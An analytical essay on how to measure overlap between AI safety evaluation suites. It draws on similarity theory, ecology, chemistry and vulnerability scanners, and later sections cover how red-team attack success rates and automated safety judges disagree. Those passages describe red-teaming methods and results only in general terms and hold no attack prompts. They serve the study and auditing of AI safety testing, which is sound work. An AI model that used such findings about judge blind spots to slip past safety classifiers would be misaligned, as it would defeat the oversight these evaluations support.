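Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, explain the preferred direction of a comparison by what the listener learns. When someone compares a with b, the listener uses what they know about b to draw conclusions about a. Someone who knows a lot about China and little about North Korea learns more from "North Korea is similar to China" than from the reverse. People should therefore prefer the better organised item as the referent, even if the other item has just as many features.

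To test this, they wrote short stories with a clear chain of cause and effect, and versions that broke the chain. For example, a monk spills his food, is dismayed because he thinks waste is a sin, and fasts for a week. In one altered version he is dismayed because the porridge was his favourite, which makes the fast hard to explain. When 48 students chose between "Story A is like Story B" and the reverse, 76% of their choices made the coherent story the referent. In a second experiment, the figure was 78% for pairs with related plots and 58% for pairs with unrelated plots.

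A third experiment tested this explanation against Tversky's. The researchers added two sentences to one of the stories, giving it more distinctive features. On a simple reading of the contrast model, this should make people more likely to choose that story as the referent. Adding irrelevant sentences made no difference, but adding sentences that contradicted the plot of the coherent story reduced the preference for it as the referent from 71% to 54%.

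A defender of the contrast model could say that salience matters more than the number of features, and that a clear causal chain is salient. Bowdle and Gentner reply that gaps and contradictions in a story tend to stand out more than the sentences that hold it together.

These experiments measured which direction people preferred, not how similar they thought the stories were, so they are a stronger challenge to the evidence from the 66 students who preferred one phrase about North Korea than to the difference in ratings. They also don't obviously explain the letter experiment, in which nobody used one letter to learn about another. Bowdle and Gentner allow for other sources of asymmetry, including item bias, and conclude that "similarity is a symmetric relation, but an asymmetric process."

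Their account does describe something auditors do. Saying that a new suite is like a well-understood one encourages people to assume it has the same strengths and gaps. But this assumption should be checked against the flag sets rather than built into a similarity score.

### Similar in what respects?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1970) objected to the idea of similarity itself, calling it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, so calling them similar means little until we specify how they are alike. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) illustrates the point with someone who says that John is similar to Bill. The listener has no idea what this means until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players, and by then the word "similar" adds little.

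Tversky knew that his theory left this question open. He wrote that people first select a limited list of relevant features for the task and then compare them, and his formulas cover only the comparison. *On the similarity of features* takes this objection further, arguing that people identify features by judging what is similar to what, so a theory of similarity can't take the features as given.

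His own experiments show how much the selection can vary. Students chose the country most similar to Austria from a set of three. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky proposed that people group the countries they see and give more weight to the features that define the groups. Poland and Hungary form a communist group, which leaves Austria with Sweden, while Norway and Sweden form a Nordic group, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

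Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary, because comparing two things helps settle which respects matter. If you say that a cloud is like a sponge, a five-year-old typically answers that both are round and fluffy, while an adult typically says that both hold water and give it back later. The two listeners use different respects, but psychologists can study and predict such differences. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011), which draws partly on Tversky's theory, likewise concludes that the critique contains valuable insights but doesn't justify abandoning similarity.

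That reply suits psychologists, who want to predict what people will find similar. It is less useful to auditors, who can't leave the choice of respects to whatever comes to mind during the comparison. They can, however, state the respects in advance: the model tested, the kind of failure that counts as one item, and the candidate pool. Goodman's advice also favours specific statements over a general one. Readers learn more from "the new suite raises 75% of the established suite's flags" than from "the two suites have a similarity of 0.6".

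### From describing judgments to scoring suites

Tversky compared his theory with expected utility theory, which economists use to analyse choices under risk. Both derive a numerical scale from assumptions about an ordering. But he wrote that the assumptions of utility theory are principles of rational behaviour, whereas his own are "descriptive rather than prescriptive". So even if people weigh the subject's distinctive features more heavily, it doesn't follow that they, or an auditor, should.

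Some of the patterns Tversky described would be faults in a scoring rule. In one experiment, 67% of students judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the two Germanies more different from each other. Tversky attributed this to people giving more weight to shared features when they judge similarity and to distinctive ones when they judge difference. A regulator would not want the same pair of suites to be both the best match and the worst match depending on how the question was worded. The score for two suites also should not change because a third has joined the list, as people's choice of the country most similar to Austria changed when Norway replaced Poland among the options.

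A description of human judgment would be useful for a different job, such as building a search tool that suggests suites experts would regard as similar. The developers would still have to estimate the weights from experts' judgments of suites, because Tversky's tests of asymmetry concern whether α is greater than β and don't give values for either. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are only an illustration.

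The focusing hypothesis puts the larger weight on the wrong flags for measuring coverage, which is the share of an established suite's findings that a new suite also makes. People would naturally say "the new suite is like the established one", which makes the new suite the subject. Flags that only the new suite raises then get the larger weight, so its score falls more for an extra finding than for a missed one.

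Suppose the established suite raises 100 flags. A narrow new suite raises 50 of those flags and no others, while a broad one raises 90 of them and 150 others.

| New suite | Shared flags | Extra flags | Missed flags | Score with α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | Score with α = 0.2, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Broad | 90 | 150 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

With the weights in Tversky's order, the narrow suite scores about twice as high as the broad one, although it misses five times as many of the established suite's findings. If the 150 extra flags are real failures, the broad suite's most valuable results lower its score. If most of them are false alarms, a heavy penalty might be reasonable, but the justification would be the trouble false alarms cause the suite's users, not where people direct their attention.

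Reversing the weights puts the broad suite ahead. An auditor can get the same scores by keeping α at 0.8 and asking how similar the established suite is to the new one, which makes the established suite the subject. This fits the focusing hypothesis, since someone worried about losing coverage would concentrate on what the established suite finds. But the auditor had to decide that missed failures matter more before choosing the subject, and Tversky's experiments could not have settled whether they do.

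## Does the asymmetry say more than which suite flags more?

Unequal weights give every pair of suites two scores, one in each direction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, suite A from the earlier example scores 0.42 against B, while B scores 0.18 against A. The direction of this gap depends only on how many flags each suite raises, which we know before comparing the flags themselves.

### The direction follows from the sizes

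If α is greater than β and the suites share at least one flag, S(A,B) exceeds S(B,A) exactly when B flags more than A. Both scores have the same numerator, s, so the higher score is the one with the smaller denominator. The denominator of S(A,B) is s + αu + βv, and the denominator of S(B,A) is s + αv + βu. The second minus the first is (α − β)(v − u), which is positive exactly when v is greater than u, meaning that B has more unique flags than A. Since the shared flags count equally toward both totals, this is the same as B having more flags overall. If β is greater than α, the direction reverses.

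Tversky derived the same condition, with total salience in place of the number of flags. In his experiments, one group of students judged which country in each pair was more prominent, and he tested whether other students' ratings showed the predicted asymmetry. They might not have, but scores calculated from flag counts always satisfy the condition, so an auditor learns nothing from the direction of their asymmetry beyond which suite flags more.

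Severity weights change what we add up, but the same rule applies. If each of A's 10 unique flags is 20 times as severe as any other flag, A's unique flags total 200, against 170 for B's. The direction of the asymmetry then reverses, with A scoring 0.13 against B and B scoring 0.15 against A. The asymmetry now shows which suite has the higher total severity, which we could also find by adding up each list separately.

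The ratio of the two containments depends only on the suites' totals. Each containment is s divided by one suite's total, so s cancels when we divide one by the other. Here 0.75/0.15 = 5, and 200/40 = 5. If the suites shared only 4 flags instead of 30, the containments would fall to 0.10 and 0.02, but their ratio would still be 5.

The same is true of any two weights that add up to 1. With 0.8 and 0.2, A's score against B is 168/72, or 2.33, times B's score against A, however many flags they share. With weights of 4 and 1, the overlap changes the ratio, which is 3 when the suites share 30 flags and 2.4 when they share 4, but it doesn't change which score is higher.

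### What the overlap adds

Suite A flags 40 failures, suite B flags 200, and they share 30. These three numbers fully describe the comparison, apart from the failures that neither suite flags. We know the first two before we compare the lists, so the comparison adds only the number of shared flags. For given sizes and weights, every Tversky index rises with that number, so we can convert any one of these scores into any other, and no choice of weights gives us more information about a single pair of suites than another. For example, if t is the containment of A in B and B has r times as many flags as A, the Jaccard index is t/(r + 1 − t). For our two suites, that is 0.75/(5 + 1 − 0.75), or 0.14.

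Weights do matter when an auditor scores several suites against the same one. Suite C, which flags 300 behaviours and shares 100 of them with B, scored above or below A depending on the weights. The ranking could change only because A and C differ in size. If both flagged 40 behaviours, the one that shared more with B would have fewer extra flags and miss fewer of B's, so it would score higher whatever the weights. Choosing weights therefore means deciding how much to penalise a suite for flagging many behaviours.

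### The ceiling on the Jaccard index

The Jaccard index has no direction, but the sizes of the flag sets limit it too. Two suites can't share more flags than the smaller one raises, and together they flag at least as many failures as the larger one does alone. The index therefore can't exceed the smaller total divided by the larger. *Speeding Up Chemical Database Searches Using a Proximity Filter* (Baldi, Hirschberg and Nasr, 2008) states this bound for molecules. For A and B the maximum is 40/200, or 0.20, which they would reach if B found everything that A finds. Their actual score of 0.14 is 71% of that maximum, though it looks low on a scale that runs to 1.

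Many programs that search for similar molecules use this ceiling to reject obvious mismatches without comparing them in detail (Dalke, 2019, *The chemfp project*). An auditor could do the same with suites. If the auditor wants a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 with B, only suites with between 100 and 400 flags can qualify. A falls outside that range, so the auditor would reject it without checking what it flagged. That would be a mistake if the auditor wanted to know whether B makes A redundant.

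Database researchers met the same problem when searching for tables that could be joined. *LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short column containing "Ontario" and "Toronto", and two candidate columns to match it with. One lists three Canadian provinces, including Ontario, and the other lists 12 North American places, including both names. The list of provinces has the higher Jaccard index, 1/4 compared with 2/12, although the longer list contains everything in the original column. (The paper prints 0.083 for the second score, but two shared names out of 12 give 0.17.) A list of 12 names cannot score higher than 2/12 against a column of two.

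Zhu and colleagues used containment instead, which gives 0.5 for the provinces and 1 for the longer list. They chose it because someone who wants to join two tables needs the second to cover the first, and extra entries in the second do little harm.

### Nestedness and turnover

A low Jaccard index can mean that a short list of flags lies mostly inside a much longer one, or that two lists of similar length have little in common. Ecologists face the same ambiguity when they compare the species at two sites. They call it nestedness when one site has a subset of the species at a richer site, and turnover when one site has different species in place of the other's.

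In 2010 the ecologist Andrés Baselga proposed a way to separate the two by splitting the Sørensen dissimilarity, which is one minus the Dice coefficient. Turnover is m/(s + m), where m is the smaller of the two counts of unique flags, and nestedness is the rest of the dissimilarity. For A and B, the total dissimilarity is 0.75. The smaller count of unique flags is A's 10, so turnover is 10/(30 + 10), or 0.25, and nestedness is 0.50. Two thirds of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from B's list being longer.

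The table compares A and B with two other pairs. In all three pairs, the suites share 30 flags and together flag 210 failures, so the Jaccard index is 0.14.

| Flags raised by each suite | Higher containment | Lower containment | Turnover | Nestedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 210 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 40 and 200 (A and B) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 120 and 120 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

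A developer could drop the 30-flag suite in the first pair without losing any findings, but dropping either suite in the last pair would lose 90.

Baselga's split uses the same three counts as everything else here. Turnover is one minus the higher containment, so anyone who has both containments can calculate it. The split makes a reader less likely to mistake a difference in length for a difference in findings. Another version, for the Jaccard index, divides A and B's dissimilarity of 0.86 into 0.40 for turnover and 0.46 for nestedness.

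Ecologists disagree about how to make the split. In 2011, János Podani and Dénes Schmera proposed an alternative that divides both parts by the total number of species at the two sites. For A and B, this gives 20/210, or 0.10, for replacement and 160/210, or 0.76, for the difference in size. Baselga objected that replacement should be measured against the species that could have been replaced.

The choice matters in practice. If B raises another 200 flags, none of which A raises, it still covers 75% of A's findings and Baselga's original measure of turnover stays at 0.25, but Podani and Schmera's replacement score halves to 0.05. If the suites instead have 40 and 200 flags and none in common, two thirds of the dissimilarity counts as a difference in size under Podani and Schmera's method, while all of it counts as turnover under Baselga's. Baselga's version seems better for deciding whether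 one suite makes another redundant, since a suite can't be nested in one that shares none of its findings.

Low turnover still doesn't prove that two suites test for the same things, because a suite that flags nearly everything will include most of what any other suite flags.

### Seven scanners on the same containers

The closest practical case is *Vexed by VEX tools*, which compares seven vulnerability scanners on 48 containers, or software packaged with everything needed to run it. Of these containers, 32 were chosen at random, eight were listed in a public registry as free of vulnerabilities, and eight had the registry's highest counts. Across all 48, the scanners' totals ranged from 191 findings for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan. The most similar pair, Trivy and Grype, had a Jaccard index of 0.694.

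The Jaccard index is not robust when totals are this far apart, although the paper describes it as "robust to variations in the size of the sets". Vexy and DepScan have an index of 0.003, which looks like almost complete disagreement, but the highest index their totals allow is 191/18,680, or about 0.010. They would reach it if DepScan had found all 191 of Vexy's vulnerabilities, and the researchers remark that the two would then be more consistent than a pair with similar totals and no overlap.

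We can work out roughly how many findings Vexy and DepScan share. The Jaccard index, J, is s divided by the two totals added together minus s. Rearranging gives:

s = J × (sum of the totals) / (1 + J) = 0.003 × 18,871 / 1.003 ≈ 56

About 56 of Vexy's 191 findings, or 30%, also appear in DepScan's results. The paper rounds the index to three decimal places, so the unrounded value could be from 0.0025 to 0.0035, which gives 47 to 66 shared findings, or 25% to 34% of Vexy's total. Vexy finds about 0.3% of what DepScan finds.

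The estimate assumes that the published totals and indices count findings in the same way, but they may not. The paper gives Vexy and Trivy a Jaccard index of 0.018. Vexy has 191 findings and Trivy has 12,288, so their index can't exceed 191/12,288, or 0.016. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. The totals may count a vulnerability once for each container it appears in, while the indices count it only once. The true share could therefore be quite different from the 30% that the published figures imply.

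Size also affects the paper's "Tversky index", which is actually the Jaccard index for all seven scanners together. Even if the other six had found all 191 of Vexy's vulnerabilities, the index could not have exceeded 0.010. It was 0 because Vexy shared no findings with either Grype or Snyk. The highest value for any five scanners was 0.034.

The researchers found that the main cause of the low agreement was the difference in which databases the scanners use. The similarity between two scanners' database lists correlated at 0.88 with the similarity of their results. Shared databases can lead to similar results, but part of this correlation may come from differences in size. If one scanner uses far fewer databases than another, the similarity between their lists has a low ceiling. That scanner will probably also report fewer vulnerabilities, which lowers the ceiling on the similarity of their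 results.

The paper recommends combining scanners with low similarity scores to cover more vulnerabilities. This is good advice when the low score comes from turnover. But if the estimate above is right, adding Vexy to DepScan would bring in only about 135 new findings, an increase of 0.7%. A scanner with 191 findings, all of which DepScan also reported, would have a very low similarity score too, and it would add nothing. Someone choosing a second scanner, or a second safety suite, should look at how many new findings each candidate would add.

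### Evidence from chemistry

Chemists have long used asymmetric weights. They describe a molecule by its *fingerprint*, a string of bits that records which structural fragments it contains, and search databases for similar fingerprints. The standard score is the Jaccard index, which they call the Tanimoto coefficient. In 1997 Bradshaw, of the drug company Glaxo Wellcome, explained how to use Tversky's index instead. If all the weight is on the features that only molecule A has, the score is 1 whenever B contains every feature of A. Putting all the weight on B's unique features finds molecules whose features all lie within A's. Bradshaw recommended the weights in between for exploring data, and thought only real applications would show their value.

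Searches with unequal weights gave different results in the two directions. Wang, Eckert and Bajorath traced this in 2007 to differences in how many bits each fingerprint has switched on. *Complexity effects in fingerprint similarity searching* (2009) explains that complex molecules tend to have more bits switched on than simple ones, which directly causes the asymmetry. The asymmetry disappeared when the chemists used a fingerprint with the same number of bits switched on for every molecule.

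Any asymmetry must come from a difference in set size, because the formula always gives two sets of the same size the same score in both directions. The experiments are still useful because they show that size differences in real databases were large enough to matter.

Chemists have also tried removing the size difference. *Complexity effects in fingerprint similarity searching* reports that randomly switching off some bits in the fingerprints of complex query molecules helped searches find more of the desired compounds, even though it discarded chemical information. The equivalent for safety suites would be to randomly drop flags from the longer list, but this can hide nesting. If we kept a random 40 of B's 200 flags, A would share six of them on average. Both containments would then be about 0.15, and we could no longer see that B flags 75% of what A flags.

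It is less clear whether asymmetric weights improve chemical searches. Willett (2011), in *Similarity Searching Using 2D Structural Fingerprints*, reviews comparisons of more than 20 similarity coefficients, none of which consistently beat the Tanimoto coefficient. Most of the coefficients depended to some degree on molecular size. Some researchers had suggested that asymmetric coefficients might help, but Willett describes their merits as still debated.

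The best argument for unequal weights in chemistry comes from how molecules bind. *Electrostatic-field and surface-shape similarity for virtual screening and pose prediction* discusses a standard benchmark in which the query molecule can be much smaller or larger than the active molecules the search should find. For the protein carbonic anhydrase, the query has on average only 0.3 times the volume of the active molecules. A symmetric score based on volume would therefore be at most about 0.3 for a typical active molecule, even one that covered the query completely. The extra volume usually extends into the surrounding liquid, where it doesn't prevent binding, so the paper's method, eSim, measures how well a candidate covers the query.

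This is a good reason to penalise extra volume less, but it comes from knowledge of proteins. The two scores for a pair of molecules would differ in the same direction even if the extra volume prevented binding. An auditor likewise needs to know whether the extra flags are real failures or false alarms, which the asymmetry of the scores can't show.

### Evidence from word similarity

In linguistics, *Improving sparse word similarity models with asymmetric measures* (Gawron, 2014) found that unequal weights brought a model's word similarity scores closer to human judgments. The model described each word by the grammatical contexts in which it appeared in 50 million words of text. "Boat" had 1,057 such features and "dinghy" had 113. If we simply count features, the Dice coefficient for these two words can't exceed 0.19, even if "boat" has every feature of "dinghy". With a weight of 0.97 on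 the features unique to "dinghy" and 0.03 on those unique to "boat", the maximum rises to 0.80.

Gawron always gave the larger weight to the rarer word, which usually has fewer features. For the best of three measures, this raised the correlation with human judgments from 0.59 to 0.71 on one standard set of word pairs, and from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.35 to 0.44 on two others. Gawron chose a weight of 0.97 because it worked best on the first set, and warned that it was probably tuned too closely to those data. But the correlation rose steadily as the weight moved from 0.5 towards its best value, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 0.97.

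These results support correcting for size, but they don't show that similarity has a direction. The larger weight goes to the rarer word whichever word comes first, so the score for "boat" and "dinghy" is the same in either order. If we likewise give the larger weight to the smaller suite, A and B score 30/(0.97 × 40 + 0.03 × 200), or 0.67, in either order. This is close to their overlap coefficient of 0.75, which is also symmetric.

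In a second experiment, which did involve a direction, Gawron used the model to find the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 nouns, with one weight for the target noun and another for the candidates. For the most common targets, a weight of 0.8 on the candidates did better than equal weights. From about the 3,500th most common noun onwards, a weight of 0.96 on the target did better. The larger weight fell each time on the word likely to have fewer features, and no single pair of weights worked best throughout. An auditor who always gives the larger weight to the new suite would have a similar problem, because the new suite may be the shorter list in one comparison and the longer in the next.

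## When do two suites' findings count as the same failure?

Every overlap index depends on the number of flags two suites share, and counting them requires a rule for when two findings count as the same failure. The earlier examples assumed that suites A and B had 30 flags in common. Under a stricter rule, the same lists might share 5, and under a looser one, all 40 of A's flags might have a match in B.

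### Four matching rules

The strictest rule counts a match only when both suites flag the same test item. It requires no judgement and works well when two suites draw on the same public set of prompts. But suites from different teams often share no items. Jin and colleagues compared 298 prompts for testing a model's defences with 200 queries for testing its hazardous knowledge. They broke each text into overlapping strings of eight characters and calculated the Jaccard index of the strings for each pair of prompt and query. Every pair scored below 0.5. Under the strictest rule, the two sets would have zero overlap whatever failures they found.

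The same check found near-copies among the 200 queries. One source had supplied 66 questions about laboratory protocols, but only 28 were distinct, and one of those appeared in 12 versions. A suite that flags all 12 versions may be counting a single weakness 12 times, so duplicates should be merged before the comparison.

A second rule counts two findings as the same failure if the behaviour is the same, even if the prompts differ. Under this rule, revealing a stored password is the same failure whether the request came by email or by chat. Auditors usually want this rule, but someone has to decide which descriptions refer to the same behaviour.

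Software vulnerabilities have catalogue numbers that help show when two findings are the same, but AI failures do not. *Vexed by VEX tools* counted two findings as the same if the identifiers for the vulnerability and the affected component both matched. But one flaw in Jinja, a piece of web software, has a different identifier in each of three databases, so three scanners could all find it and still appear to disagree. Limiting the comparison to findings with a CVE number, the most common kind of identifier, raised the Jaccard index for the scanners Trivy and Grype from 0.69 to 0.76.

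Usability researchers, who test how easily people can use a product, also have to match problems that evaluators describe in their own words. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, note that matching helps determine how far methods and evaluators overlap, yet has received little attention. In another article, Hornbæk treats matching as a way to make sense of the problems and doesn't assume that a correct matching exists. If that is right, two careful auditors could match the same lists differently, so they should publish their matches along with the score.

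Partial matches are hard to count. Suppose suite A has three flags, for revealing passwords by email, in chat and in code, while suite B has only one, "reveals passwords". Three of A's flags match one of B's, but the formulas need a single number of shared flags. The auditor can merge A's three flags into one, or go back to B's logs and split its flag by channel, which keeps more information.

The two remaining rules are coarser. An auditor can count a match when both suites flag the same category of harm, or when both flag the same model. Matching by model shows whether the suites find problems in the same models. But agent-safety benchmarks differ in both what they measure and how, as Li and colleagues explain, so two suites may flag the same model for unrelated reasons.

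### How coarse categories change the score

Suppose suites A and B each list 10 specific failures, and two of A's match two of B's. Together the suites list 18 distinct failures, so the Jaccard index is 2/18, or 0.11. Now suppose A's failures fall into five harm categories, and B's fall into the same five plus one more. If we match by category, the index is 5/6, or 0.83.

| Matching rule | A's flags | B's flags | Shared | Jaccard index | Share of A's flags found in B | Share of B's flags found in A |
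|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same specific failure | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Same harm category | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

An auditor who saw only the second row might conclude that B makes A redundant, even though B missed eight of A's ten failures. The matching rule also creates an asymmetry, because both suites list the same number of specific failures but B covers one more category than A.

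Grouping failures into coarse categories can lower the Jaccard index as well as raise it. If two suites share eight specific failures, all of them fraud, and each finds one more in a category where the other finds none, the index is 8/10 for specific failures but 1/3 for categories.

How closely findings must match depends on the decision. A regulator checking whether both suites found problems in each required risk area can match findings by category. A developer deciding whether to drop a suite needs to match specific failures.

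### Mapping findings to a shared taxonomy

Suites with different prompts have no common items to count. One solution is to sort both suites' findings into a shared taxonomy, or list of harm categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, notes that several leading laboratories now refer to the MLCommons hazard taxonomy, while many organisations keep their own definitions.

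Translating one set of categories into another is a matter of judgment. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), which sorts many datasets' labels into six categories, calls this "a documented judgment, not a measurement". The paper maps a label only if the original paper's definition fits the new category, because a name like "privacy" might mean leaking personal data in one suite and helping to track someone down in another. It also keeps every original label so that readers can redo the mapping.

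Software can do some of the sorting. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025), Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues converted the prompts from five safety benchmarks into numbers that represent their meaning, then grouped similar prompts. They found that one benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. They used six groups, though one standard method of choosing the number gave five. Using five would change any overlap score based on the groups.

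Grouping prompts also shows only which topics the suites cover. If one suite flags a model for giving dangerous instructions about weapons and another flags it for refusing a harmless question about the history of weapons, these opposite failures fall in the same group.

### Cross-running the suites

The alternative is a cross-run, in which each suite's rule scores the responses to both suites' items. Every response then has two verdicts, so nobody has to match descriptions.

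Suppose a model answers A's 100 prompts. A's rule flags 20 of the answers, B's rule flags 16, and both flag 12. The Jaccard index is 12/24, or 0.5. Both rules scored the same answers, so the disagreement comes entirely from the rules. The auditor can then repeat this with B's prompts.

A cross-run doesn't show whether the two sets of prompts uncover the same weaknesses. If A's prompts cover hacking and B's cover fraud, the two rules could agree on every answer even though the suites share no type of failure. An auditor who wants to compare whole suites therefore needs the taxonomy too. Some rules also can't be transferred. For example, a check that certain entries remain in a computer's browsing history can't score a written answer.

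### Conditions for a meaningful comparison

Two findings can have the same description and still come from tests that measured different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make attack success rates comparable. The underlying quantities must be meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and the reported rates must validly measure those quantities. To check both conditions, we need to know the threat model, meaning what counts as success, which harmful goals are in scope and what resources the attacker has. We also need to know how many attempts the testers made and how they judged the results.

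One of their examples is a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For each harmful request, the first method had 392 responses to choose from and the second had one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two rates measure different things, like a two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another.

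A comparison of flag sets can be misleading when the suites collect different numbers of responses per request. Suppose two suites put the same 100 requests to the same model, and every response has a 1% chance of being harmful. A suite that collects one response per request will flag about one request, and a suite that collects 392 will flag about 98. Their Jaccard index would be about 0.01, even if both used the same judge.

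Measurements can also be invalid because the prompts don't test what they are supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had used to test for banned political activities. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A suite that counts answers to all ten as failures would include some that don't break the policy, and a suite with a stricter definition of failure would correctly omit them.

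The judge's errors also affect the reported success rates. In one worked example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more successful attacks on the second.

Judge errors affect the overlap between flag sets more than they affect rates, because the sets match only if the judges make their errors on the same responses. Suppose two judges score the same 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. Each judge catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so each is right about 94% of the time and flags about 88 responses. If their errors are independent, they agree on only about 34 flags, and the Jaccard index is about 0.24. The judges would report the same success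 rate, but most of each judge's flags would be missing from the other's list.

### Disagreement between judges

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) came close to a cross-run by applying eight automated judges from published red-teaming papers to identical responses from two Llama models. On the 1,040 responses that a human also labelled, all eight judges rated 918 harmless and 10 harmful, and they disagreed on the other 112. The judges were therefore unanimous on 89% of these responses, but the Jaccard index for all eight together was only 0.08 (10/122), because at least one judge flagged 122 responses as harmful and all eight flagged only 10.

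The paper gives the number of extra and missed flags for four of the judges, compared with the human's 48, so we can calculate the Jaccard index for each.

| Judge | Flags | Shared with the human | Extra | Missed | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 27 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 3 | 0.66 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 6 | 21 | 0.50 |
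| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 45 | 35 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, Llama Guard 3 scores higher than the HarmBench classifier. With weights of 0.8 on extra flags and 0.2 on missed ones, the HarmBench classifier scores higher, 0.75 to 0.73. One person provided the human labels, and Wan and colleagues treat them as one explicit reference point, not as the truth.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. The search for refusal phrases counts any answer that doesn't refuse, while the HarmBench classifier counts only clear instances of the requested behaviour. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements look like errors, as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Definitions are often hard to check, since only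 five of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

Judges can flag similar shares of answers and still disagree about which ones to flag. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five models harmful questions, with and without documents to consult, and had three safety classifiers score the answers. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the other two pairs. When they added an accuracy check of each answer as a fourth rater, the joint figure for all four was 0.56.

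The differences are much larger within categories. For questions about fraud, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of answers and ShieldGemma 0.2%, so their Jaccard index for fraud can't be higher than 0.2/14.8, or about 0.01. For chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged more answers than LlamaGuard, 33.0% compared with 15.8%. None of ShieldGemma's four policies, which cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, is specifically about fraud, and this probably explains most of the gap on fraud questions. If ShieldGemma doesn't flag an answer about fraud, that is therefore weak evidence that the answer was safe.

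*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with six general-purpose models as judges. The judges' safety verdicts were closer on violence and similar harms than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. That standard is defensible, but a suite using it would share few flags on financial advice with a suite using one of the other judges.

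Human labels give some idea of how often judges are wrong. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government testing bodies gave two AI agents tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. Two judge models and human annotators marked each run as a pass or a fail. The discrepancy rate is the share of runs on which a judge and the human disagreed, excluding runs the human couldn't assess. It ranged across the languages from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other.

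Many disagreements were about partial compliance. If an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, humans marked it as a fail, while some judges marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

These rates cover only the pass or fail label. If a human thought an agent had partly carried out a fraud and the judge thought the agent had completed it, they count as agreeing. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task, so two suites that use this rule could both fail an agent on the same task for opposite reasons.

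A discrepancy rate can't be converted into an overlap score unless we know how common failures are. Suppose a judge and a human disagree on 20 of 100 runs. If the human marked 65 runs as failures and the judge marked 55, they share 50, and the Jaccard index is 50/70, or 0.71. If the human marked only five, the index can't exceed 5/25, or 0.20. Agents in the joint exercise failed about two thirds of their tasks, whereas successful attacks were rare in the human labels of Wan and colleagues. The same amount of disagreement would lower the index far more in the second setting.

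The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). People labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had classed as harmful, and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups.) Other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But the paper deliberately excluded responses that the first judge had classed as safe, so the sample was full of responses that one judge had already misclassified. Accuracy on ordinary responses, most of which are plain refusals, should be higher. The finding matters most for red-team suites, whose flag sets consist entirely of responses that a judge has classed as harmful.

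### How instructions change what red teams find

Red teams can find different failures because they received different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with an automated attacker in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. For each set, the attacker made 100 attacks on each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same.

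| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. On GLM-5.2, one of the target models, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions and 5.3% with the most specific. The researchers estimate that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model did.

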